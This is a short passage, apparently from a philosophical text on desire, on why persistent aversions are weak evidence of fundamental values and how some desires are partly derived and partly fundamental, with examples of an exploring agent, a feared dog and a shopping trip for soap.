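A lasting aversion is weaker evidence of a fundamental value than a liking that survives repeated disappointment, because avoiding something can keep an agent from learning that its estimate is wrong. If the agent in the chain had a stored estimate of −0.2 for going to the middle, and always chose the action with the highest estimate, it would take the side exit every time and never discover that the prize was available. Similarly, someone who avoids a street because of a dangerous dog may still dislike it years after the dog has died.

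Some desires are partly derived and partly fundamental. Schwarz suggests that people attach some value to carrying out their plans and following their habits, which saves them from having to think again. Suppose going to the shop is worth 5 to you for the soap you expect to buy and 1 because you had decided to go. If you then find soap in the cupboard, the value of going falls from 6 to 1, which is the part that did not depend on the soap.
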